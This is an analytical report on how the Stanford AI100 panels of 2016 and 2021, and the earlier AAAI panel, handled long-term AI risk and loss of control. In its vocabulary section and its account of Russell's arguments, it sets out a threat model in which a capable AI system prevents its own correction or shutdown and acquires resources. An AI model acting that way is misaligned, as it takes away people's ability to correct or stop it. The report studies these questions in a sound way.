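# How the Stanford AI100 Study Panels Treated Long-Term AI Risk in 2016 and 2021

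## What is the AI100 study, and what did it set out to do about long-term risk?

Stanford University has hosted the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) since 2014. About every five years, a new panel of experts reports on how AI has advanced and how it is changing society and people's lives. The first two reports came out in September 2016 and September 2021. Smith (2026) reported in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that a third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, followed in November 2026.

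The first two panels differed on long-term AI risk, meaning possible harm from AI systems much more capable than those of the day. In AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Most of the dangers the 2021 panel wrote about were harms already under way, but it also judged that losing control of AI systems was becoming more worrying.

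### How the study works

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), conceived AI100 and proposed it to Stanford early in 2014. The university accepted in June, and the project started that December. Horvitz and his wife Mary funded it with a gift, according to domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015). On a December 2016 slide in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) described the study as "endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists". Russ Altman, the Stanford professor who became its faculty director, said a university made sense because nobody could know what artificial intelligence would mean in 50 or 70 years, but Stanford would probably still be there.

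A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the project. For each report, it recruits a Study Panel and writes a charge that sets the panel's subject, period and limits. The panel works for about a year, publishes its report and dissolves. The committee then circulates the findings and prepares the next round. Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired the first, seven-member committee, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015). Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto now chairs the committee, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI administers AI100.

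The reports are intended for four audiences: the general public, industry, local, national and international governments, and AI researchers and the institutions that employ and fund them. In the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the Standing Committee described the panel members who write the reports as people whose main professional work is building AI algorithms or studying their influence on society. Each of the first two panels had seventeen members. An AI100 verdict on risk is therefore the negotiated judgement of a small group of professionals, not a survey of the field or a numerical forecast.

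After the first report, AI100 started the AI Index, which tracks AI activity and technical progress every year. Since 2021, each panel has also answered the same twelve standing questions. Both additions help readers compare one period with another.

### The vocabulary of long-term risk

Five terms recur in the argument over what the panels wrote.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would be an existential risk, but a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild would not.

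*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an important AI system. For example, a bank might let a program trade with its money, then find that staff cannot shut it off when it begins to make ruinous trades. The program would not need to be highly intelligent for this to happen, and most losses of control would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

*General AI*, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms, although it is tempting to assume that a technology that can do the first could also do the second. A general AI could do both. In 2018 Grosz, the first committee chair, and Peter Stone, who chaired the 2016 panel, still classed such a "general purpose"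 capability as science fiction.

*Superintelligence* is a stronger term, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. A chess program beats every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over the best physicists and military planners.

A *misspecified objective* is a goal that fails to capture what a system's designers or users wanted. The standard example comes from *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a 2015 article by Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president. A passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour despite pedestrians in its way.

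The case for worrying about extinction combines these ideas. If a self-driving car has a badly chosen objective, someone can correct the fault by taking the wheel. A system much more capable than its operators might foresee the correction and prevent it, since it cannot reach its goal if it is switched off. If such a system also had enough power, the loss of control could be permanent and global. A sceptic can accept everything about the car and still doubt that general AI is near, that it would lead to superintelligence, or that engineers would leave a powerful system without a reliable way to stop it.

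### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008, before AI100 began, Horvitz commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists twenty-five members, including Andrew Ng, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun. Among other things, AAAI asked the panel to consider machines that might match or surpass human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

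AAAI traced those concerns to two writers. The statistician I. J. Good had raised the prospect of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design successively better machines until they surpass human abilities. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, later wrote that progress towards an AI "singularity" was inevitable.

The members divided into three groups. David McAllester led the group on the pace of progress and on control, Milind Tambe led the group on disruptive advances in the nearer term, and David Waltz led the group on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, they met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material, and that meeting had become a model of scientists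 taking responsibility for their own work. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their report that August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had met during a research moratorium to deal with a sudden new power, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that some in the field even found disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman recorded the panel's "overall skepticism" that an intelligence explosion or a singularity lay ahead, and its members were equally doubtful that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's group wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Its members also agreed that more research into methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would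 be valuable for reducing surprises. Some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was.

The report offers little evidence about the risk itself. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability or time horizon, and they recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" without explaining that rationale. They presented the text as an interim report, and Springer reprinted it in a book under the same label (Horvitz and Selman, 2012, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*).

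Later slides by both chairs complicate this account of the panel's mood. In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides from about five years afterwards, Selman recalled that the members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. Horvitz's 2016 slides give the panel's long-term finding as "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", which suggests more disagreement than the 2009 text does, though the phrase is too brief to show how much.

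Four of the panel's members (Horvitz, Grosz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell) sat on AI100's first Standing Committee of seven. Five more joined the Study Panel that wrote the 2016 report, including Stone, its chair. McIlraith, the present committee chair, was also at Asilomar. Membership alone doesn't establish what any one of them thought about superintelligence, but AI100 began among people who had already considered the question together and, on the whole, had come away reassured.

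### Horvitz's framing memo

Horvitz concluded from the AAAI exercise that a single study could not settle such questions. His memo setting out the plan for AI100, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), proposed a programme with "a long gaze into the future" and listed eighteen examples of topics it might examine. Most concern AI in ordinary social life, including privacy, democracy, law, ethics, the economy and the slow adoption of useful tools in hospitals. Others cover warfare, crime, human collaboration with machines, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind.

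One of the eighteen entries is "Loss of control of AI systems". In it, Horvitz described the fear that superintelligences that do not act in accordance with human wishes might arise, by slow refinement or by a fast runaway process, and threaten humanity. He then asked whether such outcomes were possible, what paths could lead to them, what people could do to make them less likely, and what research would help. A study panel could have adopted those questions as a work plan. The neighbouring entry, on safety and autonomy, covers some of the technical questions, including how engineers could specify and verify safe behaviour, even in unforeseen situations, and whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and ask a person for help.

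Throughout the memo, Horvitz was also interested in the fear of AI itself. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and he thought that studies might calm them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. Under psychology, he asked what lay behind fears of superintelligence and how popular media contributed to them. Under communication, he asked whether anxiety about loss of control, which some considered premature or erroneous, might slow or stop research that would benefit humankind. He also expected that delays in fielding valuable AI would "likely continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced".

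The founding agenda included long-term risk both as an open technical problem, the loss of control of AI, and as a source of public fear. A panel focused on the technical problem would look for mechanisms and safeguards, while one focused on the fear would naturally offer reassurance. At the launch, some members of the first committee leaned towards treating the fear as the problem. Grosz hoped to move discussion "from the extremes" towards actual AI capabilities, and Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained of "uninformed and misguided perceptions".

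The memo did not require any panel to cover any particular topic. Horvitz called his list of topics "a sampling", left it to the Standing Committee to frame each study, and told The Stanford Daily that the topics might change over time.

### The public debate of 2014–15

AI100 started just as long-term AI risk reached the newspapers. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people could pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that people might get only one chance to design it well. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, also gave public warnings. Anderson's *Stanford Launches 100 Year Study of AI* reported these warnings alongside the news of the Stanford project. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks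 from technology, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and it was mild enough that people who disagreed about extinction could all sign it. More than 8,000 people did, including Dietterich, Horvitz and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

Horvitz was unpersuaded by the darker warnings. He told the New York Times so at the launch, but added that scientists should keep evaluating the technology and not simply dismiss the fears. The blog post *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!* reproduces part of the interview. In January 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) replied in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* to the "luminaries" who had spoken of a threat to humanity, and that October they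 gave their fullest statement in *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They argued that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. They conceded that nobody had explored the possibility in depth, and that systems able to redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in competence. They judged the risk of losing control to be "very small and far in the future".

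They asked colleagues to concentrate on nearer-term dangers: software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions taken too literally, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. But they also wanted deeper study of how superintelligence "or other pathways" might lead to even a temporary loss of control, and they named AI100 as one of the places for that work. By the time the article appeared, the Standing Committee had already written the charge for the first Study Panel, which was to focus on life in a typical North American city in 2030.

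## What did the 2016 report say about AI as a threat to humanity?

In his framing memo, Horvitz had asked whether people could lose control of AI and whether the fear of losing control might itself do harm. AI100's first panel wrote a few sentences on each question, nearly all in the opening pages of *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The report has no section on long-term risk. It contains an executive summary, an overview, a chapter on what AI is, a long chapter on eight areas of city life, a chapter on public policy and an appendix on the history of the field.

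Fewer than 200 words of the 2016 report deal directly with AI as a threat to people. That is well under 1 per cent of the report, which is 28,000 words long according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*. Including the panel's remarks on the pace of progress and the absence of general AI brings the share to roughly 1 per cent. By comparison, the report has about six pages on transport.

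### The passages

In these sentences, the panel described the AI systems of 2016, forecast what would come next, judged what is possible at all, and predicted the effects of public fear. Each of these four kinds of claim needs its own evidence. For example, examining existing systems is enough to check the description, but not to show that a machine nobody has built is impossible.

| What the panel wrote | Kind of claim | Limit in time |
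|---|---|---|
| It "found no cause for concern" that AI is "an imminent threat to humankind" | Forecast | "imminent" |
| No existing machine has "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" | Description | 2016 |
| Nobody is likely to develop such a machine soon | Forecast | "in the near future" |
| AI systems are unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people" | Forecast | "near-term" |
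| No "race of superhuman robots" is coming | Forecast | "on the horizon" |
| Such a race is probably not even possible | Possibility | None |
| If society meets AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", AI will slow down or go underground, and safety work will suffer | Effect of public fear | None |

None of the report's 161 footnotes supports any of these statements. The panel attributed the predictions it rejected to films, novels and "the popular press". It did not cite Bostrom, Good or the 2015 open letter, and it did not set out the case for concern before rejecting it.

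Researchers had also been making the case. ITIF (2015), a Washington think tank, summarised a debate in which Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AI could be catastrophic for humanity if people handled it badly. Stuart Russell said in the same debate that the outcome depended on what society did before any threat arrived. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but she still wanted more funding for research on building protections into future AI.

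### "Imminent"

In its best-known sentence, the panel denied only that AI was an "imminent" threat to humankind. It didn't define "imminent", but two sentences later it described the useful applications likely to emerge "between now and 2030, the period this report considers". The natural reading is that AI would not threaten humankind within about fifteen years. The panel gave no view on the threat in 2040 or 2100.

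A distant threat can still be a reason to start work now. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), used the example of a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. By the same reasoning, whether long-term AI risk deserved attention in 2016 depended on both when advanced systems would arrive and how long it would take to make them safe. The panel did not discuss preparation time.

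The panel's stated reason for the verdict was that no machine had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". It did not define the phrase, but presumably meant that no machine kept pursuing its own aims for long periods without people setting and renewing them. This was true in 2016, and the rest of the report gives plenty of evidence for it. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten the human champion at Go, could play only that game. The panel stressed that each new application took years of specialised research. That was before what the third panel, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), calls "the scaling era" of generative AI.

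Stone, the panel's chair, described the public's worry in similar terms. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* quotes him on people who fear that robots will "all of a sudden" be able to do unwanted things, and will do them "spontaneously".

In the argument from misspecified objectives, a machine does harm by pursuing the goal people gave it, not by rebelling or forming an intent of its own. Russell added that a capable system will try to acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal. The panel's statement that near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose" to hurt anyone also fails to address this argument, since a system could do great damage as a side effect of its plan.

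Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the panel, answered this elsewhere. He thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals and yet fail to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replied that the program might fully understand this and carry on anyway, because the things it was damaging would be exactly the things people had left out of its objective. This dispute is close to the centre of the wider disagreement about AI risk, but the 2016 report does not mention it.

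The panel gave better grounds for its forecast in discussing the pace of progress. It expected advances to come gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", which would give people time to adapt. The panel also thought it "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation. In a 2025 interview with ACM, the computing society, Stone quoted the passage on jobs and said it still seemed relevant.

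Gradual progress was a reasonable extrapolation, but the panel also gave evidence against relying on it. It conceded in the policy chapter that small improvements in technique, computing power or data can occasionally lead to "novel, game-changing applications". The chapter on city life gives self-driving cars as an example. Their components existed in 2000, but few people predicted that mainstream companies would be deploying such cars by 2015. No team finished a driverless race across a limited stretch of desert in 2004, yet by 2016 Google and Tesla had cars on city streets. Most forecasters had missed a large change over fifteen years, the same span the panel was trying to forecast.

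### "No race of superhuman robots"

The panel made its strongest statement in the overview. Contrasting real AI with the films, it wrote that no "race of superhuman robots" was "on the horizon or probably even possible". This combines a forecast that such robots are not coming soon with a claim that they are probably impossible, and the evidence for the two is very unequal.

The panel had good evidence for the forecast. The first commercial home robot, a vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2001 after many years of development. Fifteen years later, its successors still worked only on flat floors, while real homes have steps and staircases. Reliable mechanical parts were expensive, and the panel expected cost and technical limits to confine robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. That chapter gives no reason to expect a population of robots superior to people by 2030.

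But trouble with stairs is evidence about the next few years of robotics, not about what anyone could ever build. To argue that superhuman machines are impossible, the panel would have needed to identify a barrier, such as a physical law or a reason why machines can't surpass the human brain. Dietterich and Horvitz had suggested a possible barrier in 2015, computational complexity, but the panel did not take up their argument.

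The report's own account of intelligence suggests the opposite conclusion. The AI100 panel placed thermostats, calculators, Go programs and human brains on a single spectrum. On this view, a calculator differs from a brain only in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", and the brain has "no special status". Engineers can try to increase all of these. The panel noted that machines already beat people, at least in speed, at jobs such as scheduling thousands of flights at an airport, and it expected "super-human performance" in the perception that driving requires. Someone could accept all this and still doubt that anyone will combine such abilities in one machine, but that doubt needs a reason, and the panel gave none.

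The sentence's wording doesn't fit the reading that the panel meant only that such robots were not possible within fifteen years, by 2030. If time were the only obstacle, "possible" would repeat what "on the horizon" had already covered, and the word "even" marks it as a stronger claim. A better defence of the sentence is that "race" suggests the rival species of the films, with bodies and a shared purpose. A person might well think that far-fetched while accepting that a computer program could one day outthink people.

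Russell read the sentence much more broadly. He wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. His paraphrase goes too far, because the panel wrote "probably", referred to robots, and made no claim in that sentence about machines that merely equal people. But his main complaint, that the panel offered no argument or evidence, is right. He also asked what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected that the motive was tribalism, a wish to defend the field against what its members saw as attacks, but the text of the report cannot confirm this.

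In his December 2016 slides on the study, under a heading about the "Rise of the Machines", Horvitz reproduced the two sentences from the executive summary about an imminent threat and machines with goals. He left out the one about superhuman robots. Slides have little room, so this is weak evidence that he disagreed with it, but both sentences he kept make claims that apply only to a limited period.

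### Fear and suspicion

The panel treated public fear of AI as a danger in itself. It wrote in the executive summary that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", missteps would slow AI's development or drive it underground, "impeding important work on ensuring the safety and reliability of AI technologies". The panel stated as fact something close to what Horvitz's memo had raised as a question, and it gave no example of a technology that fear had driven underground.

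The report was more careful in its policy chapter, which said that misunderstanding, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could fuel opposition to useful technologies, and that bad regulation could stifle innovation or push it into other countries. As evidence, it cited a comparison of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, a member of AI100's Standing Committee. Strict, detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. Regulators in the United States and Germany had set vaguer goals but backed them with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there had hired privacy staff and taken more responsibility for privacy themselves.

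That comparison is useful to anyone drafting rules for AI, but it does not show that public fear leads to bad rules or reduces safety work. Worried people might just as easily pay for safety research.

Russell used the example of nuclear power to argue that the panel's kind of reasoning gets the order of events backwards. Between 1991 and 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much new capacity each year as it had just before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In his view, an industry that fails to control its risks also loses its benefits, so people who point out risks early are protecting those benefits. The panel could answer that Chernobyl damaged the industry partly by causing fear. It made a similar point about driverless cars, saying it expected their accidents to attract more attention than human drivers' accidents, even if they happened less often.

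So both sides thought that public trust depends on safety. They disagree about whether experts should talk openly about severe risks before anything has gone wrong. The panel's sentence does not help with that question because it does not separate panic from informed worry. Grosz was more precise when the report came out. Stanford News quotes her as hoping that openness about the challenges of AI would avert "unjustified fear and suspicion", whereas the executive summary has no adjective like "unjustified".

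### What the panel offered on safety

The AI100 panel said much more about the safety of ordinary AI products. It wanted cars and home robots to have reliable hardware, and self-driving cars to be tested properly in different road conditions before release. It warned that connected vehicles would give hackers new targets. It questioned whether semi-autonomous driving could last, since drivers who trust the car pay less attention to the road and are then least reliable when they have to take over. It also explained that an algorithm can discriminate by race without receiving anyone's race, because an innocuous detail such as a zip code may correlate strongly with it. The panel discussed privacy in almost every area it examined, from hospital records to police drones.

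A few passages discuss problems that would also matter for much more capable systems. The panel noted that robots that learn by trial and error must be able to explore without harming themselves or others. It thought that systems able to explain their decisions might help "prevent drastic failures". It also recognized that AI may behave in ways its designers do not expect, which is a problem for courts that compensate people only for foreseeable injuries. In each case the panel was discussing the machines of 2016 or their near successors, and it never asked what would change if a system were more capable than the people supervising it.

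The panel made three policy recommendations:

1. Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI. Officials without it might block a promising application, or approve a sensitive one on the word of the company selling it.
2. Governments should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. Under some readings of two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it was unclear whether academics and journalists could reverse-engineer a company's system to examine it.
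3. Public and private funders should spend more on interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society, including methods to assess and improve safety.

None of the report's three policy recommendations mentions loss of control, though all of them would help somewhat against it. A government worried about a dangerous system would want officials who understand it and outsiders who can legally inspect it.

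The panel also reached a consensus that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one use to another. The panel preferred separate rules for separate industries, written by agencies with enough expertise to judge the technology. It also thought it inadvisable to allow unregulated software components in safety-critical uses.

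This argument is strong as long as engineers build each AI system for one job. A car regulator can then deal with cars and a medical regulator with diagnosis. The argument is weaker for a general AI that could drive, diagnose and trade shares, because a fault in that system would appear in every sector at once and no single agency would be responsible for it. So the panel's position on regulation depended on the kind of AI it expected.

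### Dismissal or correction?

The panel may have been dismissing existential risk from AI as a fantasy. Or it may have been correcting the newspapers by telling the public that nothing in laboratories in 2016 resembled the machines in films, without making any claim about the more distant future.

Most of the text favours the second reading. Nearly every forecast has a time limit, and the Standing Committee had asked only about life in a North American city up to 2030. Grosz and Stone later explained that the panel wanted a "balanced and sober assessment", so it deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, despite their prominence in the press. The panel also did not promote its verdict on the threat. According to Grosz and Stone, it chose the report's main messages at a final meeting and printed them in the margins. None of those notes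 concerns a threat to humankind, and Stanford's own announcement left the verdict out. Reporters made the verdict news, though Digital Trends kept a time limit in its headline, writing only that the "next generation" of robots would not try to kill anyone.

However, the panel's claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible has no time limit. The panel also called the frightening portrayals of AI "fictional" without mentioning that some researchers took a version of them seriously. Grosz and Stone's explanation is less reassuring than it seems, because the panel had to judge a position before setting it aside as too pessimistic, and neither the report nor their later article explains how it did so.

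The panel's scope was also narrow. In an interview for the World Economic Forum (2015), Russell had divided the question of robots taking over the world into three timescales. In the near term, he worried about autonomous weapons in the wrong hands, and in the medium term, he asked whether robots would take people's jobs. On the longest timescale, he thought people "would be crazy to be complacent". The 2016 panel wrote at length about jobs, left out weapons because it focused on city life, and wrote only a few words about the long term.

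The correction reading is therefore right about the famous sentence but wrong about the one on superhuman robots. Anyone who cites the report as an expert finding that AI poses no existential risk is relying on half a sentence that the panel asserted without argument. The panel could easily have prevented the confusion by adding that the longer term was an open question outside its remit. The Standing Committee did this for military AI, writing in the preface that leaving the subject out was "not to minimize the importance of careful monitoring and deliberation" about it. Neither the committee nor the panel wrote anything similar about long-term risk.

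## What did the 2021 report say about losing control of AI?

The 2021 panel wrote one sentence about losing control of AI and another about research that might help prevent it. Both are in the opening paragraph of AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), a chapter of *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. The rest of the chapter covers harms already under way.

### The sentence on control

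The panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and society builds them further into its infrastructure, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It gave no example.

A more capable system can do more damage before anyone stops it, and may be harder to stop. Even a simple system can be hard to stop if essential services depend on it. Suppose every hospital in a region schedules its operations with the same program, and the program starts making bad decisions. Staff could switch it off only by closing the operating theatres, so they might leave it running.

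The panel said that the consequences of losing control were becoming more worrying, but it didn't say that losing control was becoming more likely. It didn't explain what makes control "meaningful" or how people might lose it, and it gave no probability or date. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" don't appear in the report. The sentence is broad enough that both people worried about human survival and people worried only about unaccountable software in welfare offices could agree with it.

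In a footnote, the panel cited Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book for general readers about machine-learning systems that do things their makers did not want.

### Research on misspecified objectives

In its next sentence, the panel reported new research on making AI systems "less reliant on explicit, and easily misspecified, objectives". It cited the 2020 progress report of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, but did not describe the work.

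A case later in the chapter illustrates the problem. In 2019, journalists reported that a program from the health company Optum, which helped decide which American patients should get extra care, was racially biased. The designers had kept race out of the data, but they used each patient's future cost to the health system as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less on average than care for other patients with the same medical needs, so the program underestimated how much help they needed. Although the fault lay in what the designers had asked the program to do, the AI100 panel presented this as a case of discrimination and did not connect it to its own sentence about objectives.

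One remedy is to write a better objective. Russell and his colleagues doubt that this will be enough for very capable systems, because nobody can list in advance everything that people care about. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Designers do not give the system a fixed goal. Its task is to bring about what people want, and it starts out uncertain what that is.
2. The system treats what people do, including their choices, instructions and corrections, as evidence about what they want.
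3. Since its estimate may be wrong, the system does better by checking with people before it takes a drastic step, and by letting them switch it off.

A small calculation shows why the third step follows from the first. Elsewhere in the report, the AI100 panel described an AI controller for a wind farm, which has to balance electricity output and maintenance costs against things that are harder to measure, such as noise for the neighbours. Suppose the controller is considering running the turbines at full speed all night. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would leave people better off by 10 units, and a 40 per cent chance that the noise would leave them worse off by 10. It has three options:

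- **Go ahead without asking.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Drop the plan.** The value is 0.
- **Propose the plan and let the operator veto it.** The operator approves it if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

More generally, if U is the plan's unknown value to people, the expected value of letting an operator decide is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than E[U], the value of going ahead, or 0, the value of doing nothing. But if the controller were certain that the plan was worth 10, letting the operator decide would add no value, and the controller would have no reason to protect the operator's veto. These researchers therefore want the uncertainty to be part of the design from the start.

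The result depends on a good operator. If the operator judged such plans correctly less than 60 per cent of the time, the controller in this example would do better to go ahead without asking. Anyone using the method must also decide whose wishes count. The panel recognized this difficulty, though not in the chapter on dangers. It wrote that turning the preferences of several groups into a formal goal "remains a challenging task", and that it was "naive" to expect to find a core set of universal values that engineers could build directly into AI.

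### What fills the rest of the chapter

The Standing Committee asked for the "most pressing" dangers, which the panel took to mean those in the near future. The panel explained in its chapter on opportunities that it was describing benefits likely in the near term, and that the chapter on dangers would cover pitfalls "in the same time frame".

The chapter on dangers has about 1,650 words, not counting its footnotes and a picture caption. The approximate shares are:

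| Subject | Share of the chapter | What the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical views of justice | 38% | Policing, sentencing, hiring and loans |
| Discrimination and risk in medicine | 33% | Biased or unreliable predictions about patients |
| Techno-solutionism | 14% | Treating AI as a cure for every social problem |
| Disinformation | 8% | Deepfakes, bots and fake news |
| Loss of control and misspecified objectives | 3% | The two sentences described above |
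| Surveillance and weapons | 1% | One sentence on machines that can "spy and even kill at scale" |
| Rest of the opening paragraph | 3% | Misuse and overuse in general |

Only the first four subjects have their own headings. In three of those four sections, which together make up 85 per cent of the chapter, the AI100 panel dealt mainly with software that makes or informs decisions about people, and with the bias it can introduce. Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool because it had learned from historical data to disadvantage women. An audit of another hiring tool found that it rated applicants most highly for being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. The panel also feared that courts would treat a program's estimate that a defendant might reoffend as close to a certainty.

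Some of these cases involve a modest loss of control. The panel warned that people may be unable to challenge a decision if they can't find out how a program reached it. It also described medical staff who swing between ignoring a system and trusting it even when it is wrong. A doctor who always accepts the system's answer provides little check on it. The panel discussed these examples only as problems of fairness and safety, though it could have used them to explain how people might gradually lose control of more powerful systems.

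The sentence on spying and killing cites a longer case study, in the chapter on government, about weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Dozens of countries had used limited versions for decades, for example to protect ships from incoming attacks. The AI100 panel reported researchers' fears about international stability, the spread of such weapons and who would be accountable for killings. These dangers differ from losing control because they can arise even when a weapon does exactly what its owner wants.

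The panel put a short summary of each chapter at the front of the report, but none of these summaries mentions loss of control. The summary of the chapter on AI's dangers repeats the chapter's first sentence and then moves to techno-solutionism, skipping control, objectives, and machines that spy and kill. The summary of the chapter on government does mention autonomous weapons. When Stanford HAI announced the report, it gave "algorithmic discrimination" and the use of AI for "deliberate deception" as its examples of the risks.

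### General AI and alignment

The most severe scenarios for loss of control involve machines far more capable than those of 2021. The AI100 panel thought such machines were a long way off. In its answer to the standing question on general AI, it wrote that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems", though it saw progress in three areas:

- Systems could learn from raw data without people labelling it first. Language models, for example, learned by predicting missing words.
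- A single system could learn several tasks with less risk of forgetting the earlier ones.
- Systems were getting better at applying what they had learned in one task to another.

The panel called these "only early steps". Machines still lacked common sense, including an understanding of cause and effect, and the panel thought machines might never acquire it without closer contact with the physical world. In another chapter, the panel suggested that the dominance of deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, "may be coming to an end".

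The panel did not estimate when general AI might arrive or discuss what would happen if it did. It did touch on the related technical problem of defining a system's rewards. AlphaGo needed only one reward signal, whether it won or lost, but systems in the real world may need many, and programmers usually have to define them by hand. Each one is another chance to specify the wrong objective. The panel was interested in rewards as a way to make systems more general and did not discuss this danger.

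The panel wrote far more about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, in its chapter on the field's biggest open problems. It suggested that the most inspiring challenge might be to build machines that cooperate smoothly with people and make decisions "aligned with fluid and complex human values and preferences". It thought researchers had focused too much on accuracy scores and too little on which mistakes matter. Labelling a person as a gorilla, for example, is much worse than labelling a car as an aeroplane. The panel also wanted independent third parties to be able to review why a system had acted as it did.

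Both aims would be useful with much more powerful systems, but the panel argued for them mostly by pointing to faults in existing software. Its enthusiasm for alignment therefore strongly suggests that it took the technical problem seriously, but is only weak evidence that it feared a catastrophe.

### Public fear, government and the conclusion

The 2016 panel had warned that fear and suspicion could hold back AI. The 2021 panel was more relaxed about public opinion because it thought people had begun to worry about the right things. It wrote that public understanding was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears" and towards discrimination, inequality and job losses. The panel thought media coverage exaggerated but credited it with raising awareness of "legitimate concerns" such as bias and a lack of accountability, and it did not include loss of control among them.

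The panel also objected to describing AI as humans' rival in a battle for dominance. It argued that this description hides the people and companies responsible for AI, and encourages the false belief that technology develops independently of human choices and that people are "helpless to control, alter or steer" it. The panel's example of writing that still presents AI's course as inevitable was a newspaper article about Elon Musk's plan to avert an "AI apocalypse" by merging people with machines.

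This is a fair objection to fatalism, but it doesn't answer the argument about loss of control. Someone can believe that society can choose what it builds and still fear that it will build a system it cannot stop. Most people who warn about losing control want society to choose differently. The panel did not reconcile its criticism of talk about helplessness with its own sentence about losing meaningful control.

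The report's chapter on government did not mention loss of control either. It said that more than 60 countries had started national AI initiatives but few had regulated AI as such, and it summed up the difficulty as "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly". The panel thought several remedies worth considering, including assessing a system's likely impact before using it, regulating the riskiest uses most strictly, and having governments hire private companies as regulators. It cited *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Jack Clark and panel member Gillian Hadfield, for the last proposal. All of these remedies could also help with advanced AI, though the panel did not design them for it. The panel's plainest call for caution was about care technologies such as companion robots for the elderly, where it saw "an urgent need to slow down" and require approval before products went on the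 market.

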